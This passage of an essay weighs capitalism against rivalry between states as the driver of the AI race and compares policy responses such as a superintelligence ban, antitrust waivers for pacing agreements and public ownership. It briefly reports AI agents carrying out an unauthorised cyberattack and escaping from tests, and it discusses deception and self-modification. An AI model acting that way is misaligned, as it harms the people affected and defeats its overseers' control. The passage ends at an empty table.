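Anthropic's new shareholders can't easily force it to hurry. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Few large companies have as much legal freedom to put safety before profit. If Anthropic still cuts precautions when its rivals come close, the pressure will more likely have come from customers who can switch to another model and suppliers it has already promised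 to pay than from impatient shareholders.

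## Whether the cause is capitalism, rivalry between states or something else

Even if competition is making the labs less careful, capitalism may not be the cause. Governments have raced each other to build weapons that nobody could sell. If a similar rivalry drives the AI race, changing who owns the labs might not slow it down.

### Would socialists race too?

David Chalmers, a philosopher Lovely interviewed for his Jacobin article, said that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. After the article appeared, a reader made the same objection, writing that the Soviet Union had poured resources into missiles, aircraft and spacecraft and had developed dangerous technology no more safely than capitalist countries had. In another online argument about capitalism and AI, a critic said that competing socialist states would end up in the same race, and that even under a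 communist world government, researchers and officials would compete for budgets and prestige.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the objection, because its teams could just as well be ministries as companies.

Lovely replied that he had described the world as it is and had claimed little about how another system would behave. But he thought it was significant that all the leading labs were corporations. A firm that automates labour can greatly increase its profits, while a government has to weigh economic growth and military power against stability and popular support. He also thought governments were more likely to pay to prevent a catastrophe, whereas firms would pass the risk on to everyone else.

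The earlier example of a company that skips its safety tests shows how far this reply holds. The expected cost to society was £500 million, but the owners counted only £100 million of it. Suppose instead that a government owned the company and half the expected cost fell on its own country. If the government cared about all its citizens, it would count £250 million. That is more than the private owners counted but still half the full cost, and a government might value a month's lead over a military rival at far more than £250 million.

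Another reader argued that capitalism does speed up AI progress. People who own computers can earn money from them, so they have a strong reason to buy more, while an official who spent a fifth of national income on computers would gain little personally. The first reader agreed that capitalism had some effect, but doubted that it was large enough to make capitalism the main explanation.

We could separate the effects of market competition and rivalry between states if one ended while the other continued. If the United States and China agreed to stop competing over AI, and American labs still cut precautions whenever another American lab caught up, the pressure would come from the market. If the American government instead merged the country's labs into one public body, and that body still rushed because it feared China, rivalry between states would be the better explanation.

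### Anthrax in a planned economy

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful test of whether capitalism is the cause, because nobody made a profit from it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention banning the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

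In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later became a senior manager at Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

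This counts against Lovely's suggestion that governments are more likely to take on the cost of preventing disasters. The victims could not sue the Soviet state, vote it out or read about the accident in an uncensored newspaper, so the state could pass risks on to them at least as easily as a company could.

The case also complicates the idea that rivalry was to blame. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile, so the Soviet Union no longer had an American competitor in this field. But Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. Fear of a rival can keep a race going after the rival has left it, though more openness might have helped here.

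So capitalism isn't necessary for reckless development. But we can learn less from the programme about why private companies are racing to build AI now. Biological weapons had no paying customers, which may be one reason the American government could give them up. The government would find AI much harder to give up, because some of the country's largest companies depend on it.

### China's labs and China's provinces

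China has competing private labs and a state that directs investment, so both pressures should be visible there. Lovely said he had seen claims that the Chinese Communist Party cared less about AGI than about narrower uses of AI, such as facial recognition, that would help it stay in power.

Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a journal article mainly about finance, details the policy of wide adoption that Srnicek described. Under its five-year plan, the government aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of key economic areas by 2030. Beijing, Shanghai and other cities issue vouchers that cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of training AI, and a national scheme sends computing work from the coast to inland provinces with plenty of energy.

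Even so, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released models close to the frontier in the summer of 2026. This is weak evidence of commercial pressure. Private labs were pursuing capability that was not the state's first priority, but the vouchers make training cheaper, and Chinese labs may also want to match American ones for patriotic reasons.

China's provincial governments are better evidence for rivalry in general. They compete to build AI industries, and Timcke warns that this could repeat the debt and overcapacity that followed earlier rushes into solar panels and electric cars. In 2025 Xi Jinping told provincial officials that not every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles at once. The officials don't own the data centres, so personal profit may not be their motive. But the competition Xi complained about leads to too much building, which doesn't necessarily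 lead to careless testing.

To tell the causes apart in China, a researcher would need to know when Chinese labs shorten their tests. If labs shorten them when another Chinese lab catches up, that supports the capitalist race account. If they shorten them when the government sets a deadline or America pulls ahead, the state is the more likely cause.

### What the founders believe

Some founders of AI labs wanted to be the first to reach AGI even before they had investors to satisfy. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. That December they and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, saying that it should be free from the need to make money. Profit therefore can't easily explain why OpenAI entered the race.

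Profit explains OpenAI's later history much better. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In 2025 it replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. Each change made it easier to raise money for larger models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, was a public benefit corporation from the start and also raised money from investors.

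People can also join a race that they think might kill them because they believe their own lab is safer than its rivals. Suppose two founders each think their own lab would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the other's lab a 30 per cent chance. Rushing adds 15 percentage points to both risks. Each founder would rather both labs took their time. But if the other won't slow down, each sees a 25 per cent risk from winning and a 45 per cent risk from losing, and decides to hurry. This can happen even if neither founder wants money, and at least one of them must be wrong about having the safer lab.

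A few influential people would apparently mind the worst outcome less than others would. In the forum post *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, Lovely quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Such people might build AI under any economic system that gave them the means.

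Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed a more common view in the industry. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Wang still works for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, so his warning fits the belief explanation and the race account equally well.

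The industry may have produced these beliefs. Prospect argues that technology companies spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men whose inventions the public can't understand, so successfully that the companies now seem to believe it. Investors also choose which believers to fund, and a founder who says that AGI is near and worth trillions will probably raise more than one who expects modest improvements in office software.

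A promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter offers a possible test of whether capitalism is the cause. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A lab that cared only about the result should be willing to do this, but it would be very hard for one that needed to repay investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in late 2026, but OpenAI could say that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI, or not careful enough, for the promise to apply.

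A general loss of faith that AGI is near would be a clearer test. If the labs' leaders came to think it was fifty years away, those racing because they believe in AGI would have much less reason to hurry. On the capitalist race account, companies would still rush out ordinary products and skip tests that customers didn't notice, because competition would push them to do so whatever they believed about AGI.

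### Too much capital

Timcke argues that AI investment is mainly a response to falling profitability and to what Marxists call *overaccumulation*, when there is more capital than existing production can profitably absorb. He argues that this investment has not yet laid the basis for a new way of producing. He accepts that the technology is impressive, but doubts that it can restore profits across the economy.

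His argument draws on Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall, where

rate of profit = surplus value ÷ (machines and materials + wages)

Suppose a firm spends £50 on machines and materials and £50 on wages, and its workers produce £50 of surplus value. Its rate of profit is 50 per cent. If competition forces it to spend £450 on machines and materials while wages and surplus value stay the same, the rate falls to 10 per cent. In practice, better machines may raise the surplus value each worker produces, and Marx listed several other forces that slow the fall.

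AI looks like an extreme case. Timcke cites estimates that training cost about $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $100 million for GPT-4 by 2023, with forecasts of up to $1 billion for later models. Wages are a small part of this, even though star researchers are very well paid. He adds that the labs were losing money, and that competition and free open models made it hard for them to raise prices. He presents the figures as consistent with Marx's theory, "not as its empirical proof", because the leading labs had not published audited accounts.

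Timcke also draws on the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who thought that leading economic powers turn from production to finance as they decline. British investors lent more abroad as German and American industry caught up. In the United States, finance's share of corporate profits rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2006. On this view, the sums going into AI are a sign of American decline, although he admits that data centres are also a real productive investment.

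Some of his figures have dated quickly. The first two rows below come from his article. The third uses Anthropic's opening share price and four times its third-quarter revenue.

| Anthropic | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $61 billion | $5 billion | 12 |
| Mid-2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | Over $2,000 billion | About $68 billion | About 30 |

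Revenue grew more than thirteenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that few customers will pay for AI. But investors raised the company's valuation even faster, so the valuation depended more on future profits in November 2026 than it had when Timcke's argument looked strongest.

Evidence about borrowing is mixed too. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for nearly all their investment in the first nine months of 2026 from what their businesses earned, which doesn't suggest they were short of profit. However, in *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble*, Powell calculates that capital spending at five large American technology companies rose from 8.1 per cent of revenue in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2026. He also reports that big technology companies issued more than $200 billion of AI-related bonds in 2025. These are one commentator's estimates, but they point towards the dependence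 on credit that Timcke describes.

Timcke would be wrong if the labs earned enough over several years to replace their chips and reward their investors, and if profits also rose in the ordinary firms that use AI. Those firms' profits matter because he doubts that AI can revive the whole economy, and a few labs could grow rich at their customers' expense. McKinsey's survey showed no sign of such a rise, though the firms' own customers may have received the gains instead.

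Overaccumulation could explain why so much money was available, while the race explains what the companies did with it. We could test which matters more by looking at whether companies keep spending on AI once another industry offers better returns. If overaccumulation is the main cause, money should leave AI even while rival labs keep releasing better models. If the race is the main cause, companies should keep spending to match their rivals.

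The two explanations also differ on what a crash would do to safety. If easy money is driving the labs, a crash should slow them down and give their safety staff time to catch up. If the race is driving them, the surviving labs might cut precautions further, because they would be competing for fewer investors and customers.

### Marxists who reject the alarm

Some Marxists blame capitalism for AI's harms but think the fear of catastrophe is mistaken. In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, an article for the Revolutionary Communist International, Sebastian Wittekindt (2026) concentrates on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Coxon had called this the possibility he found most frightening. Wittekindt says it "remains an impossibility" with today's technology, because bottlenecks "strictly cap" the pace of progress.

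He argues that models have improved because companies trained them on ever more data with ever more computing power, and that the models' abilities come from humanity's collective knowledge. Timcke cites a related projection that language models will use up public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The best evidence on the pace of self-improvement appeared six weeks after Wittekindt's article. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per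 cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On these estimates, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

AI is already speeding up its own development, and the extra speed doesn't come from more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Wittekindt's argument. METR also found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

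But METR did not find a runaway process. Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other labs' models.

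Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares, and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. The finding could attract investors, but it was also embarrassing for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

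An improvement in speed is also different from an explosion. Suppose each month of progress makes AI good enough to contribute a fraction *r* of a month's further progress, which in turn contributes *r* times as much again. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r) months

If *r* is 0.2, the original month becomes 1.25 months and the process stops there. The total grows without limit only if *r* reaches 1. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the real feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simplified version. He wrote before METR's assessment and said that he could be wrong, because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

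The shortage of human data may slow some kinds of work more than others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a company can have AI generate mathematics problems, keep those whose answers it can verify, and train the next model on them. Programming works similarly. This is harder for tasks such as running a hospital, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so rapid progress at Anthropic is compatible with a shortage of data for other kinds of work.

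Wittekindt therefore has good reason to doubt that an explosion is imminent, but "impossibility" is too strong. Safety problems could also arise from much less than an explosion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical paper, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still produce dangerous changes in a short time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

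Other Marxists disagree with Wittekindt. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, accepts that there is an AI bubble and that the labs' claims need scrutiny, but thinks that current methods are on track to produce AGI, with all its risks. Booth (2025), in *The anarchic AI race*, another article from Wittekindt's organisation, also describes an AI "arms race" between companies and governments, and treats it as a speculative bubble. Wittekindt can accept that competition makes labs hurry and still deny that they are hurrying towards disaster. His view would gain support if labs kept racing and skipping tests while their models stopped improving much, despite doing more and more of the research.

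Andre Damon writes for the World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a different Trotskyist organisation. In *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), he calls the dangers of powerful AI in the hands of profit-seeking companies "real". But he argues that the media and the government turned a genuine warning into a panic, which they are using to tie AI more closely to American foreign policy. He compares this panic with the warnings of a "mushroom cloud" before the invasion of Iraq. He also describes Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators as self-policing meant to head off binding regulation.

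Later events partly support him. Two weeks after his article, the White House and six companies signed an accord that no court can enforce. Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's assessment, which shows how much control a lab can keep over its evaluators, although McCandlish said this work was separate from that of the evaluators Amodei had promised.

The claim about war policy is weaker. Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon seems inconsistent with the idea that the company is merging with the military. The alarm also strengthened support for the Sanders–Casar bill, and a ban on superintelligent AI would suit neither the Pentagon nor the labs' investors. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules is ambiguous, since such rules could be strict or could replace stricter state laws.

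If the alarm is mainly a pretext, the government is likely to hold back China and favour American labs, through measures such as export controls and military contracts, while letting the labs go as fast as they like. On the capitalist race account, the labs will keep cutting precautions as long as a competitor is close behind, even when nobody is talking about catastrophe or China.

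## What each account implies for AI safety policy

If capitalism mainly slows AI down, the remedy is to remove the constraints on its development, which adds to the danger unless safety work keeps up. If capitalism mainly uses AI badly, people could put existing models to better use, even during a ban on building stronger ones. The race account supports limits that bind every developer, because one firm's restraint is hard to sustain when its customers can leave for a rival that didn't stop.

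### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. The bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to committee and had not become law by early November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a ban to top her party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January. Donald Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September he promised to encourage superintelligence,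 "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system that takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

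What a ban on superintelligence covers depends heavily on its definitions. An early summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they announced the plan on the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said might count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the early wording would have banned a product that was already reaching customers. The bill they introduced sets a higher capability threshold.

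The permanent ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, and HK01 adds unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July, so this part of the bill could affect existing models. The department could supervise the removal of these abilities, but it is hard to prove that a model can no longer deceive anyone.

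For someone who holds the race account, the bill's main attraction is that it binds every American lab at once. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

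But Congress can't bind Chinese labs. Dario Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A two-year pause in the United States alone could therefore put a Chinese lab ahead. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, which Leigh Phillips suggests could resemble the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty, so an AI treaty would need inspectors. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has called for an agreement with China that includes basic inspections.

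Someone who thinks capitalism slows AI down would see the ban as another fetter, while a critic of how capitalism uses AI could accept it, because products already on the market could stay there. However, the pause on fine-tuning would force a public hospital to wait before adapting a large open model to its own work, even if the change added nothing dangerous.

The pause could also backfire when it ends. If it lasted two years and companies doubled their computing power each year, a lab could then start a training run four times as large as it could have managed before the pause, with no experience of the sizes in between. An earlier Sanders bill would limit that build-up by stopping the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety review, worker protection and the environment, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium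 Act* (2026). But data centres also run existing models, so that bill would restrict the use of AI much more than the ban on superintelligence would.

### The cost of waiting

People who oppose a pause can argue that it would lead to preventable deaths. If AI research would produce a treatment that saves 200,000 lives a year, and a pause postponed that treatment by a year, 200,000 people would die whom the treatment would have saved.

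Whether a pause is worth the 200,000 lives it would lose depends on the disaster it might prevent. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the pause has to cut its probability by two percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If it would kill all 8 billion people, a cut of 0.0025 percentage points is enough. People who take extinction seriously will therefore accept almost any delay that reduces the risk, while those who expect only smaller disasters may reasonably refuse. Neither calculation justifies a pause that doesn't reduce the risk, for example because nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

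Similarly, if AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay leaves the economy about 1 per cent smaller in every later year than it would have been. For an economy the size of the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. Some of that money would have paid for schools and hospitals, although a critic of how capitalism uses AI would ask who would have received it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. His case is harder to answer than that of most opponents of a pause because he accepts that AI is dangerous. He still wants companies to slow down during the current period, which he considers the most dangerous.

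Casar also talks about medical breakthroughs, and says the bill would not pause all AI. He can point out that a new medicine still has to go through trials, which take years however good the model is. This answer is strongest where existing models are good enough for the research, because a pause would delay any cure that depends on a much better model.

### Letting the labs slow down together

In September, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

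AI labs need a waiver to agree to slow down because the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Suppose two labs each release a new model every six months and charge subscribers £20 a month. If the labs agree to release one a year instead, each saves the cost of a training run, and subscribers still pay £240 a year for software that improves half as often. An agreement sincerely meant for safety would have the same effects. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that others could characterise such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

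A good motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The court held that companies and professions can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, which is close to what the labs say about the AI race. Another law protects joint research, but only partially, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

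Four customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is built from the companies' own public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Public statements that everyone should slow down don't prove that the companies agreed to do so.

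American officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine cooperation on safety was already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects their remarks, suggests that companies could follow official guidance from 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks.

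Under that guidance, one lab could probably tell another how its agents escaped from a test, much as banks warn each other about a computer virus. But the guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements about what to build or when to release it, and on the race account those agreements matter most.

Cooperation between competitors can also make the public less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI labs allowed to discuss safety could likewise agree on a low standard. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

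The fettering account gives little support to a private agreement among a few labs on how fast AI may improve. Those labs would look rather like the closed guilds in the *Manifesto*. Their agreement also wouldn't change what anyone uses AI for, and by weakening competition it might raise the price of AI.

Permission to coordinate wouldn't make the labs keep their agreements, either. If a lab could gain £3 billion by releasing a model two months earlier than agreed, and had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed £6 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The labs could write penalties into a contract, but they would also need inspectors, and somebody other than the labs would have to decide when the danger had passed.

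A law that sets the pace avoids much of this, because companies can obey it without having to agree with each other. Amodei now proposes that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, which fits the race account. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

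Amodei describes a second force that works against the race. He writes that when new recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies become more interested in the practice. He says this happens almost every time, though he is describing his own company's success. His claim is most plausible for practices that are easy to adopt. A company can copy a rival's published test to attract a good researcher, but it is unlikely to delay a major product by six months to do so.

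Other lab leaders want rules for everyone. According to Jack Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, Altman and Brockman wrote in late November that shared standards were needed to keep more careful companies from being at a disadvantage. In Freedom Bunker's account, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that such rules let the incumbents write the law and "close the club behind them". Limits that apply only above a certain level of capability would spare most start-ups but still burden any that tried to reach the frontier.

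### Public ownership

One Senate bill, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, includes public ownership of the labs as a possible last resort. It would make the Department of Energy test the most advanced models and would fine companies that refuse to comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would also have to prepare options for a future in which superintelligence seems likely, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki.

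Buying the labs would be very expensive. At its opening share price in November, Anthropic alone was worth over $2 trillion. A government could instead build public data centres. Spending $50 billion a year on them would equal about 7 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The government could offer the computing power to projects with little commercial appeal, such as software that helps rural clinics spot infections.

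Public computing power addresses the complaint about use very well, but it does little about the race, because the private labs would keep competing. It might even add a competitor if the government decided to train its own frontier model. Nationalizing all the American labs would end the race between them and might also end their duplicated work, but the merged national lab could still race against China.

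Pooling companies' work in a national lab could increase the risk of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity. Suppose one American company leads another by 0.2 and their enmity is 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A national lab that pools their work might have a lead of 0.4 over its Chinese counterpart. If each government would mind the other's success as much as a disaster, enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. In this example, the merger reduces the risk only if enmity between the governments stays below 0.8.

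An international lab that both countries owned could avoid this, since neither would lose if the lab succeeded. It would be much harder to set up, because each government would have to share work it considers vital to its security.

Public ownership also doesn't make a lab careful, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed. Democracies do better, though not always in time to prevent a disaster. In January 1986, engineers at a private contractor advised NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. The contractor's managers overruled them after NASA officials questioned the advice, and all seven crew members died. NASA was a public agency with no shareholders, but it had a busy launch schedule to keep. After the accident, it grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years, far longer than any AI lab has paused.

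A careful public lab would need an independent inspector. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974, because an agency that wants a reactor to succeed is badly placed to close it. The lab would also have to publish its accidents and protect staff who report them. It shouldn't depend on sales, because G. A. Cohen's argument implies that a publicly owned lab that had to win customers might behave much like a private one.

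Governments can control AI without owning it. An essay on Common Dreams argues that powerful models depend on chips, land, electricity and permits, all of which governments can refuse. It proposes licences for training large models, independent safety evaluations and legal liability for preventable harm. It also calls for a moratorium on new sites for training the largest models until developers meet enforceable standards, exempting hospitals, universities and ordinary computing. For someone who wants AI used more but not made more powerful, this is a better fit than a halt to all large AI data centres, although inspectors may find it hard to tell what a data centre will be used for.

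The essay asks unions to make democratic control of AI a central demand. Labour power and state regulation can reinforce each other. Leigh Phillips counts whistleblowers among the people who have pressed for stronger precautions. Regulators need them because a company can hide a great deal from an inspector, and whistleblowers need a law or a union that stops their employer from sacking them. A nurses' union could also refuse to work with a system that nobody had tested properly. But workers' interests don't always match the public's. Workers who own shares in a lab may want it to hurry, and a union may accept a risky product in exchange for a promise to protect jobs.

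### Publishing models and research

Open publication seems like an obvious remedy for fettering. If labs had to publish what they learned, eight companies would not each have to pay to reach the same level of capability. If they also published their models' weights, a university or a tenants' union could adapt a model without the developer's permission.

But publishing a model doesn't give everyone the means to use it. In December, Amazon announced Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ergo saves computing power by using only 55 billion of them, or 5 per cent, for each token. All of them still have to be available, though, and at one byte each they fill about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop has 32. Amazon invites customers to run Ergo on their own machines or on Bedrock, its cloud service, but most small organisations would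 have to use a cloud service, which is the dependence that worries Srnicek.

Requiring AI labs to publish their methods could ease the race between them by reducing what they gain from being first. Suppose being ahead is worth £200 million a month. A lab that can keep its method secret for six months gains £1.2 billion by being first. If it must publish after one month, it gains only £200 million, so it has much less reason to skip a test that would take three weeks. It also has less reason to spend £1 billion developing the method. Someone who fears the race may welcome this, but someone who thinks capitalism slows AI down would want a public laboratory to pay for the work instead.

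Publishing a model's weights is dangerous because nobody can take them back. If a company finds that its chatbot helps people make a biological weapon, it can change the chatbot the same day. But if it has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and some will know how to remove the safeguards. Open models also allow more developers to get close to the frontier, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams increases the danger.

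It therefore makes sense to treat safety research differently from the models. A government could fund the safety methods that every lab needs but none wants to pay for alone, and require the results to be public. Some findings would still need careful handling, because a detailed report on how agents escaped from a test could also help someone build agents that escape.

### Shorter hours and a basic income

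Policies on hours and income directly address the complaint that the gains from automation are badly distributed. In the Weekly Worker article *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, Demarty (2025) argues that what to do with displaced workers is a problem for any society organised around profit, whichever technology displaces them. He finds talk of superintelligence "a little silly". Someone who agrees with him has little reason to want a pause in AI development but could still want a shorter working week.

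Marx's workshop example shows why a shorter working day needs a law. The capitalist who sent his worker home after six hours on full pay lost money, because his rivals worked full days and cut their price to 9 pence. Suppose a law limits everyone to six hours on full pay. Each workshop then makes 12 articles a day and spends 132 pence on materials and wages. No rival can undercut the others by working longer, so they can all charge 12 pence and make their old profit of 12 pence a day. Workers gain six free hours a day, but customers pay 12 pence instead of 9. A workshop abroad could still work twelve hours and sell at 9 pence, so the law would need trade rules or an agreement between countries, much as a pause on AI would.

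The law would also encourage automation, since a half day on full pay doubles the hourly wage. The machine in the earlier example was worth buying only if wages rose above £14 an hour, so a rise from £10 to £20 would be enough. Srnicek and Williams would welcome more automation, but anyone worried about the race would be less pleased, since higher demand for AI increases what the labs stand to gain by winning.

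A basic income funded from automation would cost about $3.2 trillion a year if it paid $1,000 a month to each of roughly 265 million American adults. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. If the government took all of it, leaving nothing for chips or salaries, each adult would get about $257 a year. A basic income would therefore have to come from much broader taxes, at least until AI raises profits in the rest of the economy.

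Such an income would do little directly to make frontier models safer, and it could make them harder to restrain. If millions of people received a payment tied to AI companies' profits, a government that paused AI would cut their incomes. Politicians in places that rely on oil money face a similar difficulty when they try to limit drilling. Funding the income from general taxation would weaken the link between the payment and AI profits.

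Shorter hours and a basic income could still help indirectly. Someone with another source of income can more easily refuse to approve software she hasn't had time to check. People who expect to share in the benefits of AI may also be less afraid of losing their jobs to it and more willing to wait for a safer version.

The table compares the five proposals under development fettering, use fettering and the race account.

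| Proposal | Development fettering | Use fettering | The race |
|---|---|---|---|
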